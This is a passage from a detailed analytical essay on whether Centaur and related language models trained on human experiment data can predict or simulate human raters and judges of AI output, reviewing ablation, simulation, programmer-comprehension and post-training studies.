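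The product experiment also helps reconcile the two sides. It was one of those in which Xie and Zhu removed only the earlier choices. Centaur needs the expert ratings to make any useful prediction, and the participant's earlier choices to predict how that person will use the ratings.

### What the instructions contribute

Removing the instructions only slightly reduces Centaur's performance in most experiments, as Liu and Ding had found. The simplest explanation is that the instructions are largely redundant. In the gardening task, for example, the text of each trial includes the tree's features, the garden, the key pressed and the points gained or missed, so anyone who read a few trials could work out the rules.

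In the subway task, by contrast, the instructions state which key moves the traveller north, south, east or west, and the trials list the neighbouring stations by compass direction. Without the instructions, Centaur's score worsens from 1.16 to 1.46, which removes about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. This is evidence against Liu and Ding's general claim, because Centaur evidently does use instructions that contain information it cannot easily get elsewhere.

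A simulated judge of AI systems would need to use the instructions it is given. The same chatbot reply might deserve approval if the instructions ask for politeness and rejection if they ask for accuracy, and the reply alone would not show which standard the rater was applying. Neither Liu and Ding nor Oh and Gobet tested whether Centaur's predictions change correctly when people receive different instructions for the same material.

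### Two weaknesses of the ablation method

When masking lowers the score, the model may have lost information it was using, or it may be responding badly to text unlike anything in its training. Oh and Gobet found signs of the second problem. In four of the 27 experiments, the models clearly predicted better from a prompt with less text than from one with more. On the subway task, for example, the average R was 0.37 with the content masked and 0.57 with the trial descriptions removed. Oh and Gobet suggest that the models may treat a placeholder such as "some points" as a real value. If so, part of the drop they attribute to missing content comes from the placeholders.

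Another of Oh and Gobet's comparisons shows how much unfamiliar text can worsen a score. They tested Socrates, a model that other researchers trained on answers from 210 social science experiments. Its larger version averaged 8.65 on Psych-101, compared with 0.98 for guessing (lower is better). They explain this by saying that learning how a population's answers are distributed can interfere with predicting one person's next choice. But a score of 8.65 means that Socrates typically gave the participant's actual response a probability of about 0.02%, which suggests that its training had not prepared it for this response format at all. The masked prompts keep the familiar format, so they should affect scores much less, but nobody has measured the effect.

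The second weakness of ablation is that it shows which information a model uses, but not whether the model uses it sensibly. Oh and Gobet addressed this by testing the effect of trial order. Using data from 768 people who had picked the odd one out of three objects, they shuffled each person's earlier trials 50 times and recorded how much the prediction for a given trial changed. The order should not matter, because the triplets were unrelated and the participants received no feedback, and shuffling barely changed the trained models' predictions. They repeated the test with data from 1,295 people who had chosen between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. Each offer in that experiment depended on the previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions.

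Both results are what a good model should produce, but they are modest evidence. A model that always predicted 80% approval would also pass the first test, because shuffling the trials would never change its prediction. Psych-101 contained only one suitable experiment with independent trials. The test is also valid only if order doesn't affect people's responses, which may not be true of raters. If a rater is more generous to a mediocre answer just after a terrible one, a faithful judge should reproduce that, so its predictions should change when the answers are shuffled.

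### Small models match Centaur only on familiar tasks

All of these ablations used experiments from Psych-101, on which the models had trained. Oh and Gobet's work on model size gives some indication of what happens on other experiments. On familiar experiments, size makes surprisingly little difference. They compared the eight models on 38 tasks, weighted equally. Scores ranged from 0.509 to 0.537, and Centaur scored 0.524. The best of the eight typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of 60%, and the worst gave it 58%.

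The training improved the eight models' scores by 0.188 on average, about ten times as much as model size did, since going from the smallest to the largest model in a family added only about 0.02. Larger adapters could also make up for a smaller model. Matching Centaur took a model with 8 billion parameters when the adapters had rank 4, but only 0.6 billion when they had rank 32. The comparison is slightly unfair to Centaur because its base parameters are stored at lower precision.

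The eight models performed very differently on unfamiliar experiments. Oh and Gobet tested them on 18 experiments from Psych-201, a newer and larger dataset. Scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, which correspond to typical probabilities of 45% and 36%. The largest model in each family did best. A developer who chose a model by its score on familiar experiments would see almost no reason to pay for a larger one, and could end up with a much worse judge.

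The gap was widest on tasks that depend on understanding language. In one, people interpret what a speaker means and choose among four options. Guessing scores 1.39, and lower is better. The smallest Llama-based model scored 1.49, the 14-billion-parameter model based on Qwen (a family of open models from Alibaba) scored 0.77, and Centaur scored 0.75. The differences were much smaller on slot-machine tasks, so a small model's success on them is a poor reason to trust it to judge arguments.

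Training on Psych-101 does not make up for a weak base model either. All fourteen trained models beat the best untrained model, Qwen3-14B, on familiar experiments, but only three did so on unfamiliar ones. The training also significantly lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems in six of the eight models, by 25 percentage points in the smallest. Binz and colleagues found no such loss in Centaur. A developer who used a small model trained this way to predict people's verdicts on mathematical answers could not assume that it could still recognize the errors people notice.

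The largest model is not always necessary. On the 15 unfamiliar experiments with a clear guessing score, Centaur achieved 46% of the possible improvement over guessing, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model achieved 45%. Qwen3 may have come so close at one-fifth the size because it is newer than Llama 3.1, the model Centaur is built on.

More data of the same kind would probably help little. Each time Oh and Gobet doubled the number of participants, the 14-billion-parameter model improved by less than before, and the last doubling improved it by only 0.008. They expect a wider range of experiments to help more, although they did not test this. For a simulated judge, that would mean adding experiments in which people evaluate AI output. A developer with such data could also repeat the ablation by hiding the answers from the model, then swapping some correct answers for incorrect ones. The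 developer would then compare the change in the model's predictions with the change in real raters' verdicts. For the rater in the first example, hiding the answers should worsen the score from 0.26 to 0.50, and swapping a correct answer for an incorrect one should cut the predicted chance of approval from 95% to 20%.

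## Can the model behave like a person when it runs on its own?

Centaur's published scores mostly measure how well it predicts a single answer. After each prediction, the model receives the person's actual choice, so a mistake on one trial does not carry over to the next. In open-loop simulation, the model replaces the person and gets no such correction. It draws a choice from its own probabilities, adds that choice to the session as if a participant had made it, and continues from there. The feedback also depends on the model's choices, because a simulated player who picks a different slot machine wins different amounts.

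### How a good predictor can fail alone

Suppose a woman plays two slot machines for 100 trials. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after trial 50 the odds swap. She starts on the better machine, notices the change after a few losses, moves to the other machine and stays there. A rule that always predicts she will repeat her last choice is right on 98 of the 99 transitions, but if the same rule is used to make the choices, it never leads to a switch.

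*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) discusses a slightly more flexible version, the repetition model, which repeats the previous choice with a fixed probability. With that probability set to 98/99, it would score 0.06 on the woman's choices, where lower is better and a coin flip scores 0.69. Playing on its own, it would switch about once per session on average, but at random times. About 37% of its sessions would have no switch, and in the rest, a switch would be as likely to come before the odds changed as after. The model predicts her choices well only because her past choices already reflect what she learned from the payouts.

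Centaur may have a milder form of this problem. Oh and Gobet's masking tests suggest it can use a person's past choices as a partial substitute for the payouts. When it runs on its own, those past choices are its own earlier samples. If it happens to pick the same machine on the first few trials, the session will look like that of a person who tends to repeat choices, and Centaur may keep picking that machine.

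### When a simulated judge has to run alone

Many uses do not require open-loop simulation. If a rater has judged 40 replies and the developer wants to know how she would judge the 41st, the model only has to predict one verdict from her earlier ones. For a single verdict from a rater with no record, prediction and simulation are the same, because the model has no earlier answers to use.

In debates with several rounds, however, a judge may give a provisional verdict after each round, or ask a question that the debaters then answer. From the second round on, a simulated judge would be working from its own earlier responses. If people kept their provisional verdict 90% of the time from one round to the next (an invented figure), about 27% of them would change their minds at least once over four rounds. A model that always repeats the last verdict would predict these people's next verdict correctly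 about 90% of the time when tested on their records, but when run on its own it would always end with its first impression. Debate would then appear to have no effect, and the simulated judge would miss the whole gain in accuracy that Carro and colleagues found in people.

A developer also needs open-loop simulation when there are no human answers to start from, such as when testing a study design before recruiting anyone. Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur this way to find the designs that produce the largest effects and to estimate how many participants a study needs. The simulated participants would have to vary as much as real ones do, because the number needed depends on that variation.

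### Where Centaur behaves like people

Binz and colleagues describe open-loop simulation as a much stronger test than prediction, and they tried it on three tasks. In the horizon task, the slot-machine game with a known number of choices left, Centaur earned 54.12 points on average and people earned 52.78, with almost identical spreads (standard deviations of 2.89 and 2.90). A statistical test supported the claim that the two averages are within three points of each other, but that is a loose standard because three points is about one standard deviation. Centaur also showed a similar amount of directed exploration (choosing a less familiar option to learn about it), which many language models do not do.

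In the two-step task, players choose between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to one planet but sometimes to the other. Suppose a ship makes its less likely trip and the player finds treasure. A "model-free" learner picks the same ship again because a reward followed it, while a "model-based" learner picks the other ship because it is more likely to return to that planet. Some people learn one way, some the other, and some mix the two. Centaur's simulated players covered the same range and clustered at both ends, as real players do. A simulated panel of judges would need this kind of variety, because many copies of an average judge would not show how often people disagree.

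For the third task, Binz and colleagues used a study in which participants played four economic games and predicted the moves of other players, who were either people or an artificial agent with matching statistics. Centaur correctly predicted 64% of the human moves and 35% of the artificial ones, and the original participants had also struggled to predict the artificial players. Live Science's article on the prompt-removal experiments, *Can AI really simulate human thinking*, presents 64% as Centaur's accuracy across a series of experiments, but the figure appears to come from this one study. A debate judge has to assess AI systems, so a faithful simulated judge should share any difficulty people have in doing so.

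These results are encouraging, but Psych-101 includes both the horizon task and the spaceship version of the two-step task, so the results show that Centaur can play familiar games in a broadly human way.

### Where it does not

Namazova and colleagues also tested three tasks and reached the opposite conclusion. They began with the game of two slot machines whose odds swap after trial 50. Psych-101 contains a similar task with several swaps. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but when each model played alone, Centaur responded only weakly to the swap, while Llama moved to the other machine more convincingly. In some sessions Centaur kept choosing the first machine to the end, and in others it chose that machine between 40% and 60% of the time, much as a random player would.

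No people took part in this test. The researchers generated the "participants" with a Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard formula for learning from rewards. After each choice, the formula updates the value V of the chosen machine:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here *r* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and α is the learning rate, which they set to 0.5. A machine's value therefore drops from 0.8 to 0.4 after one loss and to 0.2 after two. Under their settings, a simulated player choosing between machines valued at 0.8 and 0.2 picks the higher-valued one 82% of the time.

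The prediction scores for this task therefore measure how well Centaur predicts a formula, and are only weak evidence of how well it predicts people. The comparison with Llama is also limited, because Namazova and colleagues used a version of Llama that Meta had trained to follow instructions, whereas Binz and colleagues built Centaur from the base model. The two models therefore differ in more than training on Psych-101. Centaur's failure to switch is harder to dismiss. People and animals usually change machines within several trials of a swap, so a player who ignores 50 trials of poor payouts is not behaving like a person.

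The researchers used human data for the other two tasks. In each game of the horizon task, the experimenter dictates the first four choices, and the player then makes either one or six free choices. With six choices left, people more often pass up the machine that looks better to learn about the other one, and they later settle on the better machine. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a domain-specific model did, although this test used only six people. When Centaur played alone, it did not reproduce the effect of game length, and its share of best choices did not rise over the game, whereas people's did.

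The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, is not in Psych-101. Participants match cards by colour, shape or number, and have to work out from feedback which feature counts and notice when the rule changes. Centaur was less accurate than people. It made many more perseveration errors (keeping a rule after feedback that it is wrong) and more set-loss errors (abandoning a rule after feedback that it is right). It was also worse than a domain-specific model at predicting people's choices. That comparison favours the domain-specific model, whose four parameters the researchers had fitted to about 300 people doing the same task, but this advantage does not explain why Centaur made so many more errors than people.

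The card test is the most directly relevant to a simulated judge. A person judging a debate may have to abandon a first impression when a rebuttal exposes a mistake, and keep a correct view when an opponent merely sounds confident. A simulated judge that failed at both too often would misrepresent how people respond to arguments. However, sorting cards is very different from reading a debate, and nobody has run Centaur on its own as a debate judge.

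### Why the two teams disagree about the horizon task

The two teams measured different things. Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and an "information bonus", an estimate of the extra value a player gives to the less familiar machine. Namazova and colleagues compared the share of best choices at each point in the game.

A simulated player can match people's averages without matching how their behavior changes. Suppose people earn 48, 50, 52, 54, 56 and 58 points on their six free choices as they learn which machine is better. A simulated player who earns 53 points every time has the same average but shows no learning. Similarly, a player could have a realistic average information bonus while valuing information equally in short and long games. Namazova and colleagues do not discuss the earlier result, so this explanation is an inference. Differences in how the teams set up their simulations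 might also have contributed.

Other results from Binz and colleagues fit this explanation. They ran Centaur on CogBench, which measures how language models behave in seven psychology experiments. Centaur performed far better than Llama on the horizon task (*z* = 22.2, the difference measured in standard errors), but its directed exploration was only slightly closer to people's, and that difference was not statistically significant (*z* = 0.5, *p* = 0.30). All ten behavioural measures moved towards human values, five of them significantly. The largest change was in how model-based Centaur's choices were, which supports the result on the two-step task.

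A developer who tested a simulated judge only on its overall approval rate could make the same mistake. The rate might match people's exactly even if the judge's verdicts did not change when a rebuttal appeared. If a study is meant to measure the effect of rebuttals, the developer has to check that effect directly.

### Memory without human limits

A person's memory and speed also limit what they can do in an experiment. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur lacks even the most basic of these limits and therefore behaves implausibly when an experimenter makes simple changes to a task or gives absurd instructions. O'Grady (2025) reported on their tests for *Science* in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, while people commonly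 remember about seven, according to the passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025).

Centaur was trained on human performance in a digit-recall task, which is part of Psych-101. But the digits stay in the prompt, so a language model can copy them. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) describe the prompt in *Not Even Wrong* as, in effect, an unlimited external working memory. Experimenters also have little reason to ask anyone to remember 256 digits, so the training data probably contained few examples of people failing at such lengths. Centaur could learn to predict people's recall of the lists in the data without learning the limit that would apply to longer ones.

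The same gap could affect a simulated judge of long debates. If a debater's statement on page 30 contradicts one on page 2, many readers will have forgotten the earlier statement, but Centaur has both pages in its prompt. It might overestimate how often people catch the contradiction, which would make the debate look safer than it is. The risk is smaller if real judges can scroll back and search the text. A developer could also delete earlier pages from the prompt, but would first need to know what people forget.

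### Two kinds of evidence about time

Bowers also found that Centaur could be prompted to give a response time of one millisecond. Some experiments in Psych-101 include response times as text, such as "753.0ms" after a key press, and Orr and colleagues point out that any time Centaur gives is just the next piece of text it predicts. Bowers's result therefore shows that Centaur can predict a response time that is impossible for a person, not how fast the model runs.

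Binz and colleagues tested response times in another way, using Hick's law, which says that people take longer to respond when they are more uncertain. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of Centaur's predictions:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to option *i*. With two options, H is 0.69 if the probabilities are 50% and 50%, and 0.33 if they are 90% and 10%. They then used the model's entropies to predict nearly four million human response times. The resulting statistical model explained 87% of the variance, compared with 75% when the entropies came from Llama and 77% when they came from domain-specific models. These percentages include variance that the statistical model attributes to differences between groups in the data, so entropy alone explains less than 87%.

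Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that this result only restates how well Centaur predicts choices, because entropy is calculated from the same probabilities. They are right that the result is not evidence of a human-like process. Still, Centaur's uncertainty tends to be higher where people hesitate, and if that pattern held for AI output, a developer could use it to find replies that raters would struggle with. It would not show what those raters would decide with only ten seconds, and Bowers's result gives reason to doubt that Centaur would apply such a limit realistically.

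### What the brain scans add

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activity with brain activity. They used scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in versions of the two-step task that were not in Psych-101. For each person and brain region, they fitted a regression on two blocks of scans to predict brain activity from the model's internal activity, then tested it on a third block. Predictions based on Centaur correlated with the recorded activity more strongly than those based on Llama, with a peak correlation of about 0.37. The best predictions were for the left motor cortex. Participants pressed the buttons with their right hands, so Binz and colleagues suggest that this result may simply reflect how well Centaur predicts choices.

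A second analysis used scans of five people reading 1,000 short sentences. On average, Centaur's correlation with brain activity was only 0.007 higher than Llama's (95% interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and the difference was not significant in any single layer of the model. The main aim was to check that training on experiments had not damaged the existing match with brain activity, and the result suggests it had not.

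Orr and colleagues argue that the scans show only that Centaur contains slightly more information that helps predict brain activity, probably because both the model and the brain carry information about the task. Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that such matches are easy to obtain. They asked general language models to write activity values for 14 brain regions after each choice, and the best model's values had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real values.

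Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.93 is not comparable with Centaur's 0.37. They had given the models an example of typical values, and their measure compares the 14 regions with one another at a single moment. If some regions are always more active than others, a model can score well by copying the example every time. Their experiment shows that this kind of correlation is weak evidence of a brain-like process, but it does not refute Centaur's result. Neither figure measures whether a simulated judge's verdicts would match people's.

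### Does a judge need a human-like mechanism?

Much of the criticism of Centaur concerns what it explains. Orr and colleagues call it a model of behaviour without cognition. A theory of memory rules some things out, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could learn that pattern if the data contained it. They add that if Centaur's predictions failed, researchers would not know whether the cause was the training data, the method or the underlying language model.

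Da Pelo and colleagues try to measure the gap between behaviour and mechanism. On the two-step task, they give Centaur 0.96 out of 1 for matching human behaviour, but only 0.17 for having the mechanisms proposed in theories of the task. Centaur retains information between a choice and its outcome, but it does not update stored values after each reward or calculate plans from explicit probabilities, and its memory is not limited. Its overall score, which gives mechanism half the weight, is 0.42. A developer who wants accurate verdicts would give more weight to the behaviour score, although that score covers one task and leaves out response times.

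They also argue that other language models can match Centaur's behaviour without its training. Given a file about the two-step task, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). But the file listed the reward each option would give on the current trial, which human players cannot know before they choose. When the researchers removed those rewards, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.67 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.69, about the same as a coin flip. These results are weak evidence that a developer could use an ordinary language model instead of Centaur.

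The disagreement about explanation is fairly narrow. In an interview with The New York Times (2025), Binz agreed that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind, though he hopes it can serve as a benchmark for one. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, told the newspaper that the field's goal is understanding, not prediction. Prediction may be enough for a simulated judge, however. Despite their negative findings, Namazova and colleagues say that a simulator can be useful without explaining behaviour. They compare it to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes without modelling how proteins fold.

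Bowers uses a different comparison, between an analogue clock and a digital clock. The two can show the same time while working in completely different ways, and someone who only wants the time can use either. But if the power fails, a plugged-in digital clock stops and a wind-up clock keeps going. Comparing their readings beforehand would not have revealed this difference, however often they matched, but knowing how each clock works would have.

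For example, a model with a memory store of about seven items would predict that people fail to recall 256 digits, even if its designers had never tested anyone on such a list. Centaur has no such store, so it would need examples to predict this failure. But a human-like mechanism does not guarantee good predictions on new tasks. In Maggie's farm, the apple-picking game, the domain-specific model had an explicit theory of learning and still did far worse than Centaur.

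A simulated judge does not need to reach its verdicts the way people do if developers can check them against people's verdicts on similar material. How it reaches them matters when developers cannot check, for instance because the AI output is longer or more sophisticated than anything raters have judged before. Orr and colleagues recommend Centaur for purposes where errors would do little harm, or where conditions are stable and the model does not have to extrapolate. Errors would do little harm in a trial run of a debate study before recruiting people, but deciding whether a new AI system is safe to release meets neither condition.

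Another of their objections matters less for simulating human judges. They note that people did many of the Psych-101 experiments with pictures and time limits, while Centaur received a written version, and nobody has tested whether people behave the same way with the written version. Raters who judge a chatbot's replies or a written debate already read text, so the model and the raters can receive the same material.

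A developer could test this directly and fairly simply by having people judge complete debates of several rounds, then running the model alone on the same debates, with none of the people's answers in its prompt. The comparison should include how often judges change their minds, which arguments lead them to do so, and how much they differ from one another. Some debates should include a contradiction many pages after the original claim, to test whether the model notices it more often than people do.

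## How well does it predict people whose work resembles judging AI output?

The published test of Centaur that most resembles judging AI output uses programmers reading code, which is already very different from the tasks in its training data, Psych-101. Those are mostly short learning, memory and choice tasks, with about a sentence of text for every choice. Oh and Gobet put the median length of a participant's whole session at 4,183 tokens. A debate transcript can be that long by itself, and the judge has to understand all of it to give a single verdict. These differences matter because Oh and Gobet found in transfer tests that models of this kind predict less well on unfamiliar experiments.

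### Nine studies of programmers

Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, asked whether Centaur could predict how programmers respond to questions about code. They started from a review of 95 articles on the subject, 62 of which gave no link to their data. The other 33 articles yielded 33 studies. The researchers dropped four studies whose data they could not obtain, six with incomplete records, and 14 whose tasks relied on diagrams, asked for long written answers or needed prompts too long for the models. That left nine studies. Excluding tasks with long answers or long prompts removed some of the work that most resembles evaluating AI output.

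The researchers wrote out each participant's session in Centaur's format, then had Centaur and Llama predict the responses from identical prompts. Any difference between the models therefore comes from Centaur's training on Psych-101. The table gives their average negative log-likelihoods (lower is better), and the last column gives Centaur's lead in standard deviations (0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium).

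| Task | People | Responses | Centaur | Llama | Centaur's lead (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the readability of Java code | 121 | 12,100 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 0.23 |
| Comparing pieces of C-like code, answering on a scale | 97 | 1,164 | 1.62 | 1.56 | −0.06 |
| Rating readability and filling gaps in Java code | 104 | 2,598 | 4.27 | 4.87 | 0.20 |
| Saying what JavaScript code outputs | 208 | 2,067 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
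| Saying what Java code outputs, with varied indentation | 22 | 88 | 4.40 | 5.41 | 0.60 |
| Saying what confusing C code outputs (first study) | 73 | 6,069 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.18 |
| Saying what confusing C code outputs (second study) | 42 | 498 | 4.16 | 4.24 | 0.05 |
| Yes/no questions about Java code | 14 | 420 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Yes/no questions and counting errors in Java code | 22 | 550 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.21 |

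Centaur did significantly better than Llama in seven of the nine studies. In the second study of confusing C code, the difference was not significant, and in the comparison study Centaur did slightly but significantly worse. Across all responses, Centaur averaged 1.63 and Llama 1.85, a lead of 0.17 standard deviations for Centaur. Nearly half of those responses are readability ratings, so the readability study has a large influence on the average.

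This is good evidence that training on psychology experiments helps a little with a very different kind of task. But the remaining error is large. On the yes/no questions in the study of 14 people, where guessing scores 0.69 (a probability of 50%), Centaur typically gave the participant's actual answer a probability of 63%. In the three studies that scored above 4, people typed longer answers, and Centaur typically gave the exact text a probability between 1% and 2%. These scores overstate the error, because a nearly correct prediction counts as wrong if a single character differs.

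The comparison study deserves more attention than its small effect suggests, because AI developers often collect preferences through comparisons and it is the only one of the nine studies built around them. If its scale had five points, as such scales often do, random guessing would have scored 1.61, and Centaur's 1.62 would be no better than chance.

### Rating code for readability

Of these tasks, rating code is the most like grading a chatbot's reply, because the rater reads something and rates its quality on a scale without an answer key. All 121 people rated the same 100 pieces of Java code.

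Centaur's score of 1.40 means it typically assigned a 25% probability to the rating a person actually gave, compared with 21% for Llama. Guessing on a five-point scale would give 20%. Centaur's score was therefore about 13% of the way from guessing to perfect prediction, and Llama's was about 3%.

A model could do that well without reading any code. In an invented example, 5% of ratings are ones, 20% twos, 35% threes, 30% fours and 10% fives. A model that always gave those five probabilities would score 1.43, almost level with Centaur. Lehmen and colleagues compared Centaur only with Llama, so their results don't show whether Centaur would beat predictions based only on how often people use each rating.

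They also tested what information the two models were using by removing the code, the task description or the person's earlier responses, in every combination. In the five studies where most participants had to work out an output or fill gaps, predictions became much worse without the code, as one would expect, since the code determines the right answer. In the readability study, removing any one of the three made relatively little difference to either model, and Centaur predicted people's opinions of the code almost as well without seeing it.

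That result is worrying for a simulated judge. The masking tests on Psych-101 had suggested that Centaur uses the content when every trial presents something new to evaluate. Readability ratings also present something new each time, but Centaur seems to have relied mostly on the kind of information that would let it predict a rater's usual leniency.

Two explanations are possible. Raters may differ so much in taste and leniency that the code explains little of the variation in their ratings, in which case no model could gain much from reading it. Or the ratings may depend heavily on the code, and Centaur may be poor at recognizing what people find readable. The 121 ratings of each piece of code are enough to estimate the noise ceiling, which could settle the question. If the ceiling were much lower than 1.40, the second explanation would be correct.

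Lehmen and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from the nine studies together. They measured how Centaur's lead over Llama changed when they removed each kind of information. The lead shrank from 0.172 standard deviations to 0.127 without the code and to 0.131 without the task description, but it grew to 0.425 without the person's earlier responses. They infer that Centaur makes better use of the task, while Llama relies more on the earlier responses.

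The inference is reasonable, but the effect is modest, since removing the code left about three-quarters of Centaur's lead intact. The jump to 0.425 may also have occurred simply because earlier responses show a model what form an answer takes, such as a single digit. Centaur was trained on millions of short answers, so it depends less on these examples. Lehmen and colleagues give this explanation for prompts with all the information removed, and it could apply here too.

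Three of the nine studies, including the comparison study, used "atoms of confusion", short patterns of code that programmers tend to misread. In these three, Llama made better use of the code than Centaur. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that misreading such patterns involves mental processes that Psych-101 covers poorly. An oversight team would most want a simulated reviewer to predict this kind of mistake, because a reviewer who misreads the code may approve a harmful program.

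### Using a chat assistant as a simulated person

It would be easier to ask an ordinary chat assistant, instead of Centaur, to answer as a human rater would. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such assistants predict people. Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a product that follows instructions, reasons step by step or handles images.

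The test used Psych-201, which contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. The researchers measured how well the base and post-trained versions of three open model families (Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3) predicted the responses of participants held out for testing. The base model predicted responses better in almost every comparison, but the differences were small. On average, its lead was 0.11 standard deviations over versions trained to follow instructions, 0.14 over reasoning models and 0.07 over vision models.

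Overconfidence is at most part of the explanation. A model that only became overconfident would still rank the same answer first, so it would pick the person's actual answer as often as before. The post-trained models picked it less often, so they also favoured different answers from the ones people gave.

The gap was widest in reasoning and the psychology of language, which are both central to judging written arguments. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's rules of thumb and biases from human writing, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If that is right, an assistant that has learned to calculate the 2% chance of illness correctly may have become worse at predicting that many patients would accept 95%.

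Newer assistants fall further behind their base models at predicting people. In successive generations of Qwen, the gap for instruction-following versions grew from 0.02 to 0.04, then to 0.13 and 0.16. The base models got better at predicting people over the same period. A team that upgrades its simulated raters to the latest assistant would therefore benefit from a better base model but lose some of that benefit in post-training.

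Describing the participant to the model did not help either. Researchers often give a model a persona, such as a 35-year-old German woman with a university degree, hoping it will answer as that person would. Binz and colleagues preceded each session with an interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. It was negligible even in developmental studies, where age is known to affect behaviour.

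This test is limited because the model also saw the participant's earlier answers, which may already contain most of the information a persona would add. A persona might still help predict a rater's first verdict, before there are any earlier answers to use.

For simulating a person, these results favor starting from a base model where one is available and supplying the rater's past verdicts rather than a description of her. They also favor leaving out the usual chat formatting, which made predictions worse, especially in Qwen3. Further training does not always make predictions worse. It improved those of Centaur, which started as a base model, by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10) on the Psych-201 tasks that were new to the model. The effect of further training depends on whether it rewards the answer a person would give or the correct one.

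Psych-201 provides little evidence about evaluators. Its added experiments are mostly about learning from rewards, taking risks and interpreting language. The closest to judging AI output are probably one on spotting phishing emails, one on how political orientation affects preferences for publishing historical research, and a few on judging whether a sentence is grammatical or a substituted word is acceptable. The study list also includes an item labelled "inductive argument evaluation", which would be closer still, but the label appears to be a mistake because the cited work is about deceptive signals in cyber defence. Binz and colleagues report the effect of post-training by broad domain, which does not show how well any model predicts people's responses in these particular tasks.

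### Training on surveys, games and social media

Other groups have tried to widen the training data, and the best documented effort is Socrates, a pair of models from Stanford. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 American survey experiments. Each record includes the person's age, race, income, politics and other details. In a typical experiment, people read a headline about young Americans' lack of savings, then rate how worried they are about the economy from 1 to 7. Reading a passage and responding with a rating is closer to an evaluator's job than choosing between slot machines.

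The researchers trained on 170 of the experiments and tested on the other 40. Their main measure was the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. A score of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the full length of the scale. The best version of Socrates scored 0.151, compared with 0.205 for the model it was built on, 0.174 for GPT-4o and 0.203 for answers spread evenly over the scale. On a seven-point scale, 0.151 is about 0.9 points. The researchers estimated that a fresh sample of real people would score 0.125.

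Before training, the model did no better than an even spread of answers, and training closed about two-thirds of the gap between it and the estimate for real people. An error of 0.9 points still makes it hard to measure the effect of a change. If adding a rebuttal to a debate moved people's ratings by half a point, the error could easily hide the effect, unless the error was about the same with and without the rebuttal. Kolluri and colleagues note that earlier simulations with language models overestimated the effects of experimental treatments by a factor of two to ten.

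Socrates did much better when it was trained on some data from the same experiment. After training on three-quarters of the conditions in each experiment, the distance on the remaining conditions was 0.063, compared with 0.219 for the untrained model. A team that had already tested several forms of debate on people might therefore predict a new variant far better than a team without such data.

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLLM*, trained models on data from ordinary life online. They filtered posts from Reddit, Twitter and Blogger and reviews from Amazon down to about 5.5 million records. A language model then wrote profiles of the users, descriptions of their situations, and questions and answers about what they did, thought and meant. The researchers drew about 1.2 million training examples from this material and held back 132,869 for testing. They report that the trained models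 predict users' actions and thoughts better than their base models do, and also score better on two outside tests of social reasoning.

The Amazon data are especially relevant here because 1.7 million of the records are people's own evaluations of products. But the model learns to write reviews in a user's style and to guess which product the user will buy next, and neither task is the same as predicting a rating. A language model also wrote the answers to the questions about inner thoughts, so a high score on those questions partly measures agreement with that model's interpretation of a person.

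Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) present Be.FM as a general model of human behaviour that can predict decisions, infer people's characteristics, suggest what shaped a situation and apply findings from behavioural science. Kolluri and colleagues list its training data as 883,350 answers to personality questions, 82,057 records of economic games and 2,703 research abstracts. Its Hugging Face page offers access only on request, which limits independent testing.

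An overlapping team later measured how much this kind of training helps. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on 649,394 examples from the same three kinds of source. Training improved the models' match to the overall distribution of people's answers by 46% to 63%, but improved their predictions of individual people by only 4% to 12%. The test used new examples of the same kinds of task, so these figures do not show how well the models would do on unfamiliar tasks.

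### One rater or a whole panel

Socrates shows a sharper version of the same split between crowds and individuals. As its match to the crowd improved, its accuracy for individuals (100 minus the average error as a percentage of the scale) fell from 72.9 to 69.5, where guessing scores 61.2. Kolluri and colleagues point out that the two goals conflict. If 80% of raters approve a reply, a model that always answers "approve" matches a randomly chosen rater 80% of the time but portrays the panel as unanimous. A model that answers "approve" 80% of the time portrays the panel correctly but matches a randomly chosen rater only 68% of the time.

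BehaviorBench tests Centaur, Socrates and recent chat models on economic games, a personality survey and questions about behavioural science. Of the 20 models, Centaur ranked second at matching distributions and eighteenth on individual-level tasks. The individual-level ranking is a slightly unfair measure of how well Centaur predicts people, because some of those tasks reward winning a game or answering economics questions correctly. But Centaur was also weak at predicting individuals. Given all but one of a person's survey answers, it predicted the missing answer correctly 36% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 5, a recent chat model.

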